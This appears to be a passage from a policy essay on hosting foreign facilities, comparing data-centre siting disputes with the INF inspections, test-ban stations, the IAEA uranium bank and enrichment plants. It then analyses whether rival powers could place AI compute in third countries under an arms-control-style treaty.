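In Focaldata's *Data centres have a black box problem*, 24% of British respondents chose direct payments to nearby households as what they wanted from a data centre, 21% chose cheaper energy and 19% chose work or apprenticeships. A community fund, a say in planning and a council stake in the site each drew less than 10%.

Winning residents over with cash would be expensive. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked Americans who did not support a local data centre how much money would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, so paying that much would win over only about half of them. Paying it to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, more than Google planned to spend on the Cerrillos project. But that would be less than 1% of the cost of a $30 billion AI cluster like Stargate UAE.

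Hosts have tried to protect other electricity users more than to give neighbours a discount. In 2021 Ireland's regulator stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid around Dublin. It began allowing them again in December 2025, but each must have generators or batteries that match its demand on the grid, and must get 80% of its electricity from renewable sources within six years. These conditions raise the cost of building there, but they address a real problem. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centres' demand could approach half of Ireland's generation by 2030.

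Water has been easier to deal with. ZData uses only treated wastewater at Gelang Patah, and Johor has banned two categories of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres a day, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). Google's switch to air cooling is the best evidence that such changes work, since it led 14 of the parties at Cerrillos to drop their case. Water is still an issue in Johor. Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026) reports that the state's chief minister, asked in late November about the effect of data centres on water and power, promised not to sacrifice residents' welfare for investment.

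Tax sharing is mostly untested. The German government intends to give municipalities a larger share of the trade tax that data centres pay, according to Silicon Saxony's *A majority is open to having data centers in their own backyard*. This would give councils a reason to approve data centres, but residents would gain only if councils spent the money on something residents valued. Other hosts have instead cut taxes for data centres. Virginia's tax breaks cost the state about $1.6 billion in 2025.

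A host could also ask for computing time for its universities and companies. The Emirates have negotiated something similar at the national level, with a fifth of the imported chips reportedly going to G42. But computing time would do little for residents with dust in their homes, and there is no good evidence that it has ever won over a site's neighbours.

Publishing a site's energy and water use costs little, but it could help or hurt the owner. EU rules already require larger data centres to report both, though the public sees mainly national totals. At Cerrillos, the water figure became public only after a court fight, and it gave opponents their best argument. An owner with modest consumption has more to gain from publishing early than one that needs millions of litres of water a day.

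### When the owner claims damages

A host government that gives in to protesters may have to compensate the foreign owner. Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim directly against the host government before an international tribunal. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* explains how this could work for data centres. The law firm published it as advertising and has a reason to make such claims sound promising, but the cases it cites are real.

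The company first has to show that a treaty covers it and its investment, which can include permits and grid connections as well as buildings. It then has to show that the state broke one of the treaty's promises. The two most relevant promises are to compensate investors for expropriation and to treat them fairly. Cancelling a permit can count as expropriation if it destroys most of the investment's value. Fair treatment rules out arbitrary decisions and may protect expectations that the government created through specific commitments. A town council's actions can count as the state's. If the company wins, the tribunal usually awards money rather than ordering the state to restore the permit.

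Bear Creek, a Canadian mining company, won such a case against Peru in 2017. Peru had revoked the decree behind Bear Creek's silver project after long local protests, and the tribunal called this an indirect expropriation. Bear Creek had asked for over $500 million, but the tribunal awarded about $18 million, roughly what the company had spent. Ontario paused offshore wind projects although it already had a contract with an American-owned developer, Windstream. Canada had to pay 25.2 million Canadian dollars because Ontario had left the company's position unresolved and had done little to settle the scientific doubts behind the pause. Germany settled a much larger claim in 2021, paying the Swedish state energy company Vattenfall €1.425 billion after speeding up Germany's exit from nuclear power.

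A company refused a permit after protests does not always have a valid claim against the government, because tribunals generally accept rules that apply to everyone, serve a public purpose and follow a fair procedure. Google could in principle have brought a claim over Cerrillos under the free trade agreement between the United States and Chile, but it would probably have been weak, because the court there had applied environmental law and left Google free to apply again. A company would have a stronger claim if a government made it written promises about tax or power, let it build, and then cancelled only that company's permit. When Spain cut its subsidies for renewable energy, investors who had relied on specific promises did better than those who had relied only on a general law.

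These treaties give foreign owners a remedy that domestic ones lack. An American company that loses a vote in Ohio has to rely on American courts, whereas a foreign company might also have a treaty claim. A national government may therefore have to pay for a town's decision, which gives it a reason to resist local pressure. The risk grows once building starts, so acting on objections is least expensive before the host issues the permit. Johor can turn down future projects near homes at little legal risk, but closing ZData's finished halls could be expensive.

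## What do treaty facilities on foreign soil show?

Some foreign facilities are set up under international agreements, and their neighbours have often objected less than the neighbours of data centres. The examples here are missile inspectors' posts, nuclear-test monitoring stations, a uranium store in Kazakhstan, and enrichment plants that run on sealed foreign machines. Governments have taken much more care over who owns the uranium and the enrichment plants, which are valuable in themselves, than over who owns the posts and stations, which are cheap and only collect information.

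### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each could post up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but not go inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, and the Soviets to Magna, a town of about 20,000 near Salt Lake City, Utah.

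Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. Their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, let the Americans tell them apart without entering the plant:

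1. The plant declared any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile before it reached the gate.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
3. If the plant said that a large vehicle held no missile, it had to demonstrate this.
4. If the plant said that the vehicle did hold a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and take an image of the inside.
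5. Eight times a year, the inspectors could look at a missile inside its open canister.

Opening canisters would not have been enough without X-ray imaging, which could check every missile. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure) and one was a disguised SS-20. Opening eight canisters at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be 67%.

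The Soviets had less to look for in Utah, because the Magna plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in June 1987. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet inspectors used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether large cargo exceeded the dimensions of a Pershing II first stage. The Soviets chose not to install an X-ray machine.

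The Americans at Votkinsk led confined, repetitive lives on about 2.5 acres beside the plant, working 12-hour shifts in a small metal building full of monitors. Phyllis Sanders, the team's nurse, recalled that they had to ask a full day ahead to leave the compound, that the Soviets often refused, and that an escort always went with them. The Soviet inspectors in Utah had an apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The United States built the complex, but the Soviet Union had to pay for it because the inspecting country bore the cost of its resident inspectors.

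The inspectors had a diplomat's immunity from prosecution, and their living quarters were inviolable. The host could reject any proposed resident inspector and could later have an inspector removed for breaking the rules. It also examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival to make sure the equipment could do only what the treaty required.

#### The X-ray dispute

The most serious dispute was over CargoScan, the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk. American experts declared it ready in early 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its magnetic tape storage, its operating procedures and its safety. On 1 March they refused to send a missile railcar through it. The railcar stayed in the American compound under constant watch until the Soviets took it away on 9 March.

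The Americans exercised their right to have that canister opened, but two more missile railcars left the same day without an X-ray. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns, and the X-ray machine was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In his Moscow Times article *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, Justin Lifflander calls the episode a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

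The treaty's overlapping checks probably helped the inspections survive. When the X-ray was unavailable, the inspectors could still measure the railcars and ask to see inside a canister, so neither government had to choose immediately between giving in and abandoning the treaty.

#### Reciprocity

Each government had inspectors in the other's country, so it had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. The history's chapter on planning, the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, notes that events at Votkinsk and Magna influenced each other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Magna to see it for themselves.

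Later events suggest that this mattered. The last Russians left Magna in May 2001, when the 13 years ran out. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under another arms treaty, START, until December 2009. Russia, which no longer had inspectors at an American plant, complained that the arrangement was one-sided. The next treaty, New START, had no resident inspectors. This is only one case, and relations had worsened for other reasons too.

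The INF Treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) recounts. This is weak evidence against resident inspection, because the accusation concerned a cruise missile that Votkinsk did not make, and the treaty's inspections had ended years before. It does show how limited such inspection was, since the inspectors could vouch only for what left one factory.

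#### What the neighbours thought

The US Senate approved the treaty that brought Soviet inspectors to Magna, Utah. The town's residents never voted on hosting them but got used to the idea. Deseret News' *Utah welcomes Soviet inspectors* describes 13 cheering schoolchildren with a banner at the airstrip and a gift of 1,000 paper cranes. The inspectors were later invited to service clubs and sports events.

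Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah predicted that the inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, and worried about the defence companies within the 31 miles they could travel, according to Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home*. The government responded by sending escorts with them everywhere. It eventually relaxed the limit and let them visit all of Utah's national parks.

The people of Votkinsk had no say either, and few safe ways to object.

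Many of the banned missiles stood in allied countries that had not signed the treaty, including at Greenham Common in England. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that these countries also had to consent to on-site inspections. Britain had to admit Soviet inspectors to check that the American missiles it had hosted were gone.

### Stations that listen for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 monitoring facilities in 89 countries. They consist of 170 seismic stations for vibrations in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations for very low-frequency sound in the air, 80 radionuclide stations for radioactive particles and gases, and 16 laboratories.

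The host normally owns, runs and guards its stations. The treaty's organisation in Vienna certifies them and pays for most of the network, although hosts cover most of the running costs of the auxiliary seismic stations. The instruments sign their data electronically, so the organisation can detect later tampering. Every member state can get the results. A host therefore gives up very little. No foreign troops or officials live at the station, and the host's own scientists can use the data, for example to study earthquakes. Public consent has hardly come up, probably because most people don't know the stations exist.

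The host can undermine this arrangement by turning a station off. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Within days, four Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. By 20 August two of the stations were transmitting again and had begun to send the missing data.

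Russia had a legal point, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023 but said it would keep its stations running. If the treaty were in force, its members could suspend a state's rights or take the matter to the United Nations, but for now the organisation can only ask for cooperation.

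Three seismic stations and one infrasound station detected the explosion. Vibrations cross borders whether or not a government cooperates, which is also how the network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests without a station in North Korea. Vibrations alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, but radioactive traces can if the wind carries them to a working station. The stations that stopped transmitting in 2019 were the ones that could have shown what had exploded. Technical faults may explain some of the gap, but the timing is suspicious.

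### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a stock of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. The uranium can fuel reactors but would need much more enrichment to be used in bombs. The stock is a last resort for countries that lose their normal supply, and is meant to give them less reason to build enrichment plants. It held 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). That is enough to run one large reactor for about three years.

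Under the host agreement, the IAEA owns the uranium, but Kazakhstan has most of the responsibility. The IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), the official French text, makes the uranium inviolable and protects it from search, requisition and expropriation. Kazakh law otherwise applies to the bank. Kazakhstan guards the site and pays for its electricity, heating and local staff, while the IAEA pays one euro a year for storage.

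The IAEA's uranium storage site in Kazakhstan is inviolable, with three exceptions. Kazakh regulators can enter for safety inspections, the plant's operator can enter to do its job, and the authorities can enter in an emergency. The operator must record each visit and report it to the IAEA, which can also add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment. The agreement for Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg also has an emergency exception, but gives the host no right to inspect. The uranium agreement gives more protection against power cuts. It lists electricity among the services Kazakhstan must provide, and if supply fails, the IAEA's needs get the same priority as those of essential government bodies.

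An international convention makes the plant's operator liable for a nuclear accident, and the operator remains liable even if Kazakhstan leaves the convention. Kazakhstan therefore accepts much of the risk from nuclear material it does not own. The IAEA is liable for other damage that its own staff cause.

Neither party can end the agreement at will. It runs for ten years from 31 January 2017 and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice, so the deadline for stopping the first renewal was the end of January 2026. Between renewals, the agreement can end only if both parties agree, or if one accuses the other of a serious breach and waits a year. If a breach by Kazakhstan forces the uranium to be moved abroad, Kazakhstan pays for the move.

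The IAEA also needed consent from Kazakhstan's neighbours, because the country has no ocean coast. Russia agreed in June 2015 to let the uranium cross its territory, according to NS Energy. China signed a similar agreement in April 2017, as World Nuclear News' *Chinese transit assured for LEU Bank* (2017) reports. The second route matters because Russia is a major seller of enriched uranium, and a customer might need the bank because it had fallen out with Russia.

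#### Who agreed to it?

Kazakhstan volunteered in 2011 to host the IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank, and its parliament approved the agreement in December 2016 without a referendum. Kazinform's *Kazakh Parliament ratifies agreement on IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank* gives the energy minister's reasons for the choice of Kazakhstan, including its non-nuclear status and its experience in supplying nuclear material.

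This region had unusually good reasons to object. The Soviet Union carried out 458 nuclear tests at nearby Semipalatinsk until popular protests helped end them in 1989, according to The Express Tribune. But the Ulba plant had already handled nuclear material for more than 60 years, so the bank added a storage building to an existing site. Donors paid the roughly $150 million needed to establish the bank and run it for its first ten years.

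A proposed nuclear power plant near Lake Balkhash caused much more argument than the uranium bank. RFE/RL describes a public discussion at which a critic warned officials that future generations would damn them, before well-built men dragged him from the microphone. In a referendum in October 2024, about 71% of voters supported the plant. The critic's treatment is a reason for caution in interpreting both that result and how little protest the uranium bank drew.

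### Enrichment plants the host cannot look inside

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride very fast to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The machines can serve either purpose, so their designs are among the most closely guarded in industry. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and helped the country build a bomb.

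Suppliers have since sold centrifuges on "black box" terms. The supplier makes the machines and installs them with its own staff. The customer's employees control the gas flow in and out but may not open the casings or see the drawings. This is practical because a good centrifuge runs for many years without repair, and an operator can usually shut off one that fails and leave it in place.

Inspectors can check such a plant without learning how the machines work, because uranium that goes in must come out. To make 1 kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.95% from natural uranium (0.711%), with waste at 0.25%, a plant needs

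(4.95 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25) ≈ 10.2 kilograms of feed,

and leaves about 9.2 kilograms of waste. An inspector who weighs and samples the cylinders can tell whether material is missing. This would not reveal uranium that the operator never declared, or a few machines rearranged to enrich further. In 1983 the main centrifuge states and the IAEA therefore agreed on a compromise for commercial plants, under which inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice but see only what they need to see.

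#### France, the United States and China

The French firm Orano owns and runs France's Georges Besse II plant, which opened in 2011. The Enrichment Technology Company supplies the plant's centrifuges but keeps the design secrets. Orano owns half of that company, and Urenco, a British, Dutch and German group, owns the other half.

Urenco also owns the American plant. It opened in Eunice, New Mexico, in 2010, under a 1992 agreement between the American government and Urenco's three home governments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the plant, and American officials with security clearances can see the secret information they need to do this.

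Urenco's group had first tried to build at Homer, Louisiana, between two mostly Black communities. Residents fought the plan, and in 1997 a federal licensing board refused a licence, partly because officials had not properly examined whether racial discrimination had influenced the choice of site. The group abandoned Homer, met more opposition at Hartsville, Tennessee, and then settled on Eunice, where local leaders wanted the plant. The objections were mainly about fairness, safety and radioactive waste. As with data centres, foreign ownership was not the main concern, and a licensing process gave opponents a real chance to stop the project.

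China bought Russian centrifuges under a 1992 agreement and installed them in plants it owned at Hanzhong and Lanzhou. The IAEA inspected at Hanzhong. By 2013 China had announced its own centrifuge. That doesn't prove it had copied the Russian machines, since it had worked on centrifuges for decades. But a supplier that leaves thousands of machines in another country for years is relying on the customer's promise not to copy them, as well as on the casings that hide the design.

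Russia offered foreign governments a different arrangement at the International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk, Siberia. UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* reprints the center's founding agreement. Countries such as Kazakhstan could buy a share in the center and a claim on its enrichment services, but Russia, as the host, did not give them access to the technology.

### Ownership, guarding, inspection and closure

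| Facility | Who owns it? | Who guards it? | Who inspects? | Who can close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF posts | Guest owns the instruments, host the factory | Host | Guest checks what leaves the factory | Either state, by leaving the treaty; otherwise ends after 13 years |
| Test-ban stations | Host | Host | The organisation in Vienna certifies them | Host, in practice |
| Kazakh uranium bank | IAEA owns the uranium | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan and the IAEA | Either, every ten years or after a serious breach |
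| Eunice, United States | Urenco | Urenco, under US rules | US regulator | Urenco or the US regulator |
| Georges Besse II, France | Orano | Orano and the French state | French regulators, Euratom (the EU's nuclear agency) and the IAEA | Orano or France |
| Hanzhong, China | China | China | IAEA and China | China |

The first contract to run the American post at Votkinsk was worth $1.8 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Soviet housing in Utah cost $1.6 million. Georges Besse II cost about €3 billion, more than a thousand times either amount.

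A host has almost nothing to gain from seizing an inspectors' post. The Soviet Union's property at Magna was mostly prefabricated modules, measuring equipment and furniture, and by the end the Russians were looking for charities to take some of what they left behind. If Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, seized the uranium bank, it would gain enough fuel to run one reactor for a few years but would frighten its uranium customers.

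An enrichment plant is a much more tempting target for seizure because it could supply the host for decades. France and China already own the plants on their soil, so they have no reason to seize them. Urenco owns its plant in New Mexico, but the company's home governments are American allies. Cold War rivals accepted each other's inspectors, who had no valuable assets to lose. None of these agreements let an adversary of the host own a multibillion-dollar plant on the host's soil.

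## Could rivals place AI compute abroad under a treaty?

Under a proposal called Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if their agreement broke down. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo named the two host countries in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%.

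### Why send the chips abroad?

Under Plan A, both governments would first declare their AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a contributor to the scenario.

The foreign sites are insurance against a later collapse of the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from another research group, explains why a collapse could be worse than never having had a deal. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than if there had never been a deal.

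Plan A therefore makes the new compute easy to destroy, while each country keeps roughly its pre-deal amount in storage, out of its rival's reach. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both. One is a kill switch: American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The other is to build where the rival can get at the site. He expects that if Chinese forces moved to annex an American data centre in Mongolia, the staff would destroy their own chips first. (The word "annex" is an awkward one in Canada, which President Trump spent part of 2025 describing as a future 51st state.)

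Mongolia lies between China and Russia, and Canada is a US ally that shares a long border with the United States, so neither host is a distant neutral country. The plan depends on this, because each owner's compute has to be where its rival can reach it more easily than the owner can.

Other proposals depend less on where chips are located. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, and each country could verify compliance for itself. This could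 work even if every chip stayed in its owner's country.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the same institute, compares two ways of checking where chips are. Governments could start physical inspections immediately, but inspectors would need access to the sites. Chips could instead report their own location, but this is technically harder. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), proposes putting simple verification hardware into data centres and building one "mutually verified data center". Both sides would trust it to run computations on private data, so each could check the other's claims without seeing its secrets. The shared site would presumably be much smaller than the ones it checked. If it were in a third country, the host's position would be closer to that of a country with a nuclear-test monitoring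 station than to Mongolia's under Plan A.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed a US-led partnership of allies to develop advanced AI. This mostly raises the problem of hosting an ally's compute, which is easier than hosting a rival's.

By September 2026, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. These steps are still a long way from choosing a site in Mongolia.

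### At home, on the rival's soil or in a third country

| | At home, under inspection | On the rival's soil | In a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect? | The rival, when the owner lets it in | The rival, at any time | The host, and the rival if the treaty allows |
| Who could copy the weights? | Insiders, perhaps inspectors | The rival | The host, or a rival that bribes or pressures it |
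| Who can cut the power? | The owner's government | The rival | The host, or whoever supplies its grid |
| Who can seize the chips? | The owner's government | The rival | The host, or a rival next door |
| What would a strike involve? | An attack on the owner's homeland | Nothing, since the rival already holds the site | An attack on the host's territory |

Keeping compute at home protects the weights best and needs nobody else's consent. But inspectors can report a breach but can't stop it, so if one power broke the treaty, its rival could only threaten it or attack its homeland. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes one American's call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. Kokotajlo objects that missiles aimed at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war.

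Putting each power's compute on the other's soil would solve that problem but create a worse one. China could stop an American breach in minutes by cutting the power, but its engineers would also have American chips and weights within reach every day. An exchange of hostages works better when the holder can't use the hostage, whereas if China took the chips and weights intact, it would gain what the United States lost.

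Placing the compute in a third country is a compromise, and it involves another government with its own interests. In Mongolia, the power supply listed in the table would be a concern. The country's grid has carried less than 2 gigawatts at its winter peaks, and some of that comes from Russia and China. A 1-gigawatt American campus, the size of Stargate UAE, would need its own power station. Otherwise, China could cut off part of its supply without using military force.

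Placing AI chips in a third country is worth the trouble only to the extent that the United States and China distrust kill switches. If the switches worked perfectly, neither would need a host, because chips in Virginia could stop as soon as Beijing withheld the code they need to run. But Forethought points out that a government planning to cheat might secretly disable the switches, and it couldn't hide moving a data center out of Mongolia.

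### How much compute would have to be abroad?

Suppose a government is considering whether to break the treaty. Let p be the chance that somebody detects the breach and the host acts on it, s the share of the government's compute that is abroad, V the total value of its compute, and G what it would gain from cheating. If the host's action destroys the foreign share, the threat deters a breach when

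p × s × V > G.

With the invented values p = 0.5, V = 100 and G = 15, the share s must exceed 15 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.3, so more than 30% of the compute must be abroad.

Getting a large share of compute abroad may be the easiest part. In the figures Forethought takes from the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033. If all new compute were placed abroad while existing compute stayed at home, the foreign share would pass 30% in about three months and reach 80% after a year.

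Getting p up to 0.5 is harder because several conditions must all be met. If there is a 90% chance of detecting the breach, an 80% chance that the host can act in time and a 70% chance that it is willing to, p is about 0.5. If the chance that it is willing falls to 30%, p drops to about 0.22, and the share that must be abroad rises to 69%.

Forethought's main worry is whether the host would be willing to act, and in Plan A the same worry applies to the rival. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks also protects a side that cheats in Plan A. If the United States cheated, China might not destroy American data centres, because the United States would then destroy China's. Destruction would also hurt China more. By 2040 in the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States, but if both lost everything except their stored chips, it would have only a tenth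 as much.

Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centres would have huge consequences, and says it should, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. He concedes that a rival might be "too chicken" to act against a breach that will probably turn out fine. His defence is fair for moderate dangers, but less convincing for a danger that experts disagree about until it is too late.

Under this condition, foreign hosting can't deter cheating if the gain is large enough. Since s can't exceed 100%, the largest expected loss in the example is 50, so no amount of compute abroad would deter cheating that offered a gain of 60. A government that thought superintelligence would let it dominate its rival might put the gain far higher. It could also copy the new model's weights to safety before losing the chips, and so keep most of the gain even if caught.

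A faster shut-off lowers the share of compute that must be abroad. If the host stops the work before the owner gains anything, an owner that cheats gets G only when nobody catches it, and the condition becomes p × s × V > (1 − p) × G. With the original numbers, having 15% of the compute abroad would be enough, but with a gain of 60, it would take 60%. A host that can cut the power within minutes is therefore much more useful to the treaty than one that can destroy the building only after a week of debate.

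### When the host has its own plans

So far the host has been a referee that acts only on real breaches. An actual host might seize a site because it wanted the chips, or shut one to please the rival. Let q be the chance of this happening to an owner that keeps the treaty. That owner loses q × s × V anyway, so cheating adds only the difference, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × s × V > G.

| How the host behaves | p | q | Share that must be abroad |
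|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only on real breaches | 0.5 | 0 | Over 30% |
| Sometimes seizes or shuts a compliant site | 0.5 | 0.1 | Over 37.5% |
| Favours the rival | 0.6 | 0.3 | Over 50% |
| Favours the owner | 0.2 | 0 | Over 75% |

In the third row, an owner with half its compute abroad would expect to lose 0.3 × 50 = 15 by complying with the treaty, which is as much as it could gain by cheating. It would probably not sign.

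Canada has acted for one of these powers against the other before. In December 2018 it arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Within days China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and held them until September 2021. A Canadian government that cut the power to a Chinese data centre could expect similar treatment, while one that refused to do so would face pressure from the United States. China would reasonably suspect that Canada would give in to that pressure, so Canada probably belongs in the third row.

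An owner that broke the treaty could also bribe the host to keep its data centres running. If 30% of its compute were in one country, it would pay up to the value of that compute to avoid losing it. Spreading the sites over several countries would make this harder, because the owner would have to bribe every host, but it would also complicate the plan. Forethought asks where Europe's data centres would go once Europe caught up. If some were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to trust China to help stop a European breach.

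The treaty could also give the rival its own shutdown switch. Suppose the host and the rival each have, independently, a 50% chance of stopping a real breach and a 5% chance of shutting a compliant site. The required share is about 23% if either can stop the work alone and about 61% if both must agree. Letting either one act deters cheating better, but it also lets a hostile government shut the site for other reasons. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of Plan A, imagines China doing so because its economy, which depended less on chips than America's, would suffer less from losing them.

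### Terms a host could ask for

A country asked to host the data centres has more bargaining power than most countries with a foreign base, at least before anyone builds. Kokotajlo calls placing the sites in Mongolia and Canada a "huge concession" to those countries, because they too could then destroy the data centres. The terms below are drafted from the host's side and based as far as possible on agreements governments have already signed.

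| Term | What the host would ask for | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Host and rival inspectors count chips and record every visit, but connect nothing to the machines | The American post at Votkinsk; the visit log at Kazakhstan's uranium bank |
| Permitted uses | A list, with host approval for anything else; silence means no | Spain's 1988 bases agreement |
| Shut-off | A brief power cut on suspicion, a longer one on evidence, destruction last | None; the 1990 X-ray dispute comes closest |
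| Defence | Host guards the site; owner pays for air defences but sends no troops | Kazakhstan guards the uranium bank |
| Liability | Owner pays for any damage, including from an attack on the site | NATO SOFA: the visiting state usually repays 75% of claims |
| Local benefits | Rent, a share of the computing, and power plants that stay | Djibouti's rent; G42's reported fifth of the Emirati chips |
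| Ratification | Votes in the national parliament and the local council | Greenland's and Denmark's votes in 2026; Zeewolde's council vote |
| Exit | Ten years, renewable, with a year's notice; supervised removal of the chips | The uranium bank |

#### Shut-off

The shut-off rule is the hardest to write. Forethought thinks a delay of days could be fatal, because an intelligence explosion might finish in that time. No ordinary political process is that fast. Arbitration under Estonia's data-embassy treaty, for example, can take months just to begin.

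One option is for the host's permission to expire unless renewed, as in Spain's agreement and Plan A's kill switches. A host could renew a site's power daily and withhold renewal if inspectors raised an alarm. The owner's backup generators would have to be small, because large ones could keep the site running after the host cut the power.

The first cut should also be small enough for the host to use on weak evidence. If a site is worth 100 over four years, a three-day pause costs about 0.2. Experts settled the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk in five days, so three to five days is a plausible time for settling a technical dispute. A host would find it much easier to impose a pause than to destroy a data centre, which should raise p. To keep the host from using pauses to extort money, the treaty could require it to compensate the owner for any that prove groundless.

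Graduated cuts would partly address another objection in *Is it Actually a Deal?*, that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of threats and destruction. In the scenario's example, an American president and Xi Jinping argue over a Chinese company's research until Xi agrees to ban it. One of the plan's authors replied that he would welcome a better structure, but that this loose one is better than no agreement. That may be true for the United States and China, but a host would be foolish to accept such a loose structure, because the procedure determines whether somebody attacks its territory.

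#### Defence and liability

A ban on the owner's troops helps both the rival and the host. Forethought worries that a government planning to break the treaty would fly in soldiers to hold its data centres, and suggests keeping the owner's military out of the host country altogether. Mongolia's constitution already forbids stationing foreign troops there unless parliament passes a law to allow it. But the host must then defend the data centres alone against everyone else, including terrorists and states outside the treaty.

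The owner's liability should probably go further than in any of the precedents. Kazakhstan could accept much of the risk from the uranium bank because that risk is small and nobody plans to attack the site. A Plan A host would be accepting a data centre that two governments had designed so that it could be destroyed. It should want the owner to put money in a fund abroad before construction starts, because the owner may not pay once the data centre is gone.

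#### Benefits and exit

Kokotajlo suggests that Mongolia, which has almost no AI industry, might ask to see inside the data centres and to own some of them. Ownership would make the host less willing to shut a site down, because a host that owned a fifth of the site would lose a fifth of its value. Rent and any other benefit tied to the site would have the same effect. The treaty could reduce this reluctance by continuing the rent payments for a year after any justified shut-off, from a fund to which both powers contribute.

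If chips last four years, a ten-year term would cover two and a half generations of them, so the owner would mainly risk losing its buildings and power lines at each renewal. Each renewal would also give opponents of the site a chance to block it, as Filipino senators did in 1991. Both powers would probably ask for a much longer term. If neither would sign for ten years, the host would learn something about how they saw the deal.

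### Objections

#### Would either power keep its word?

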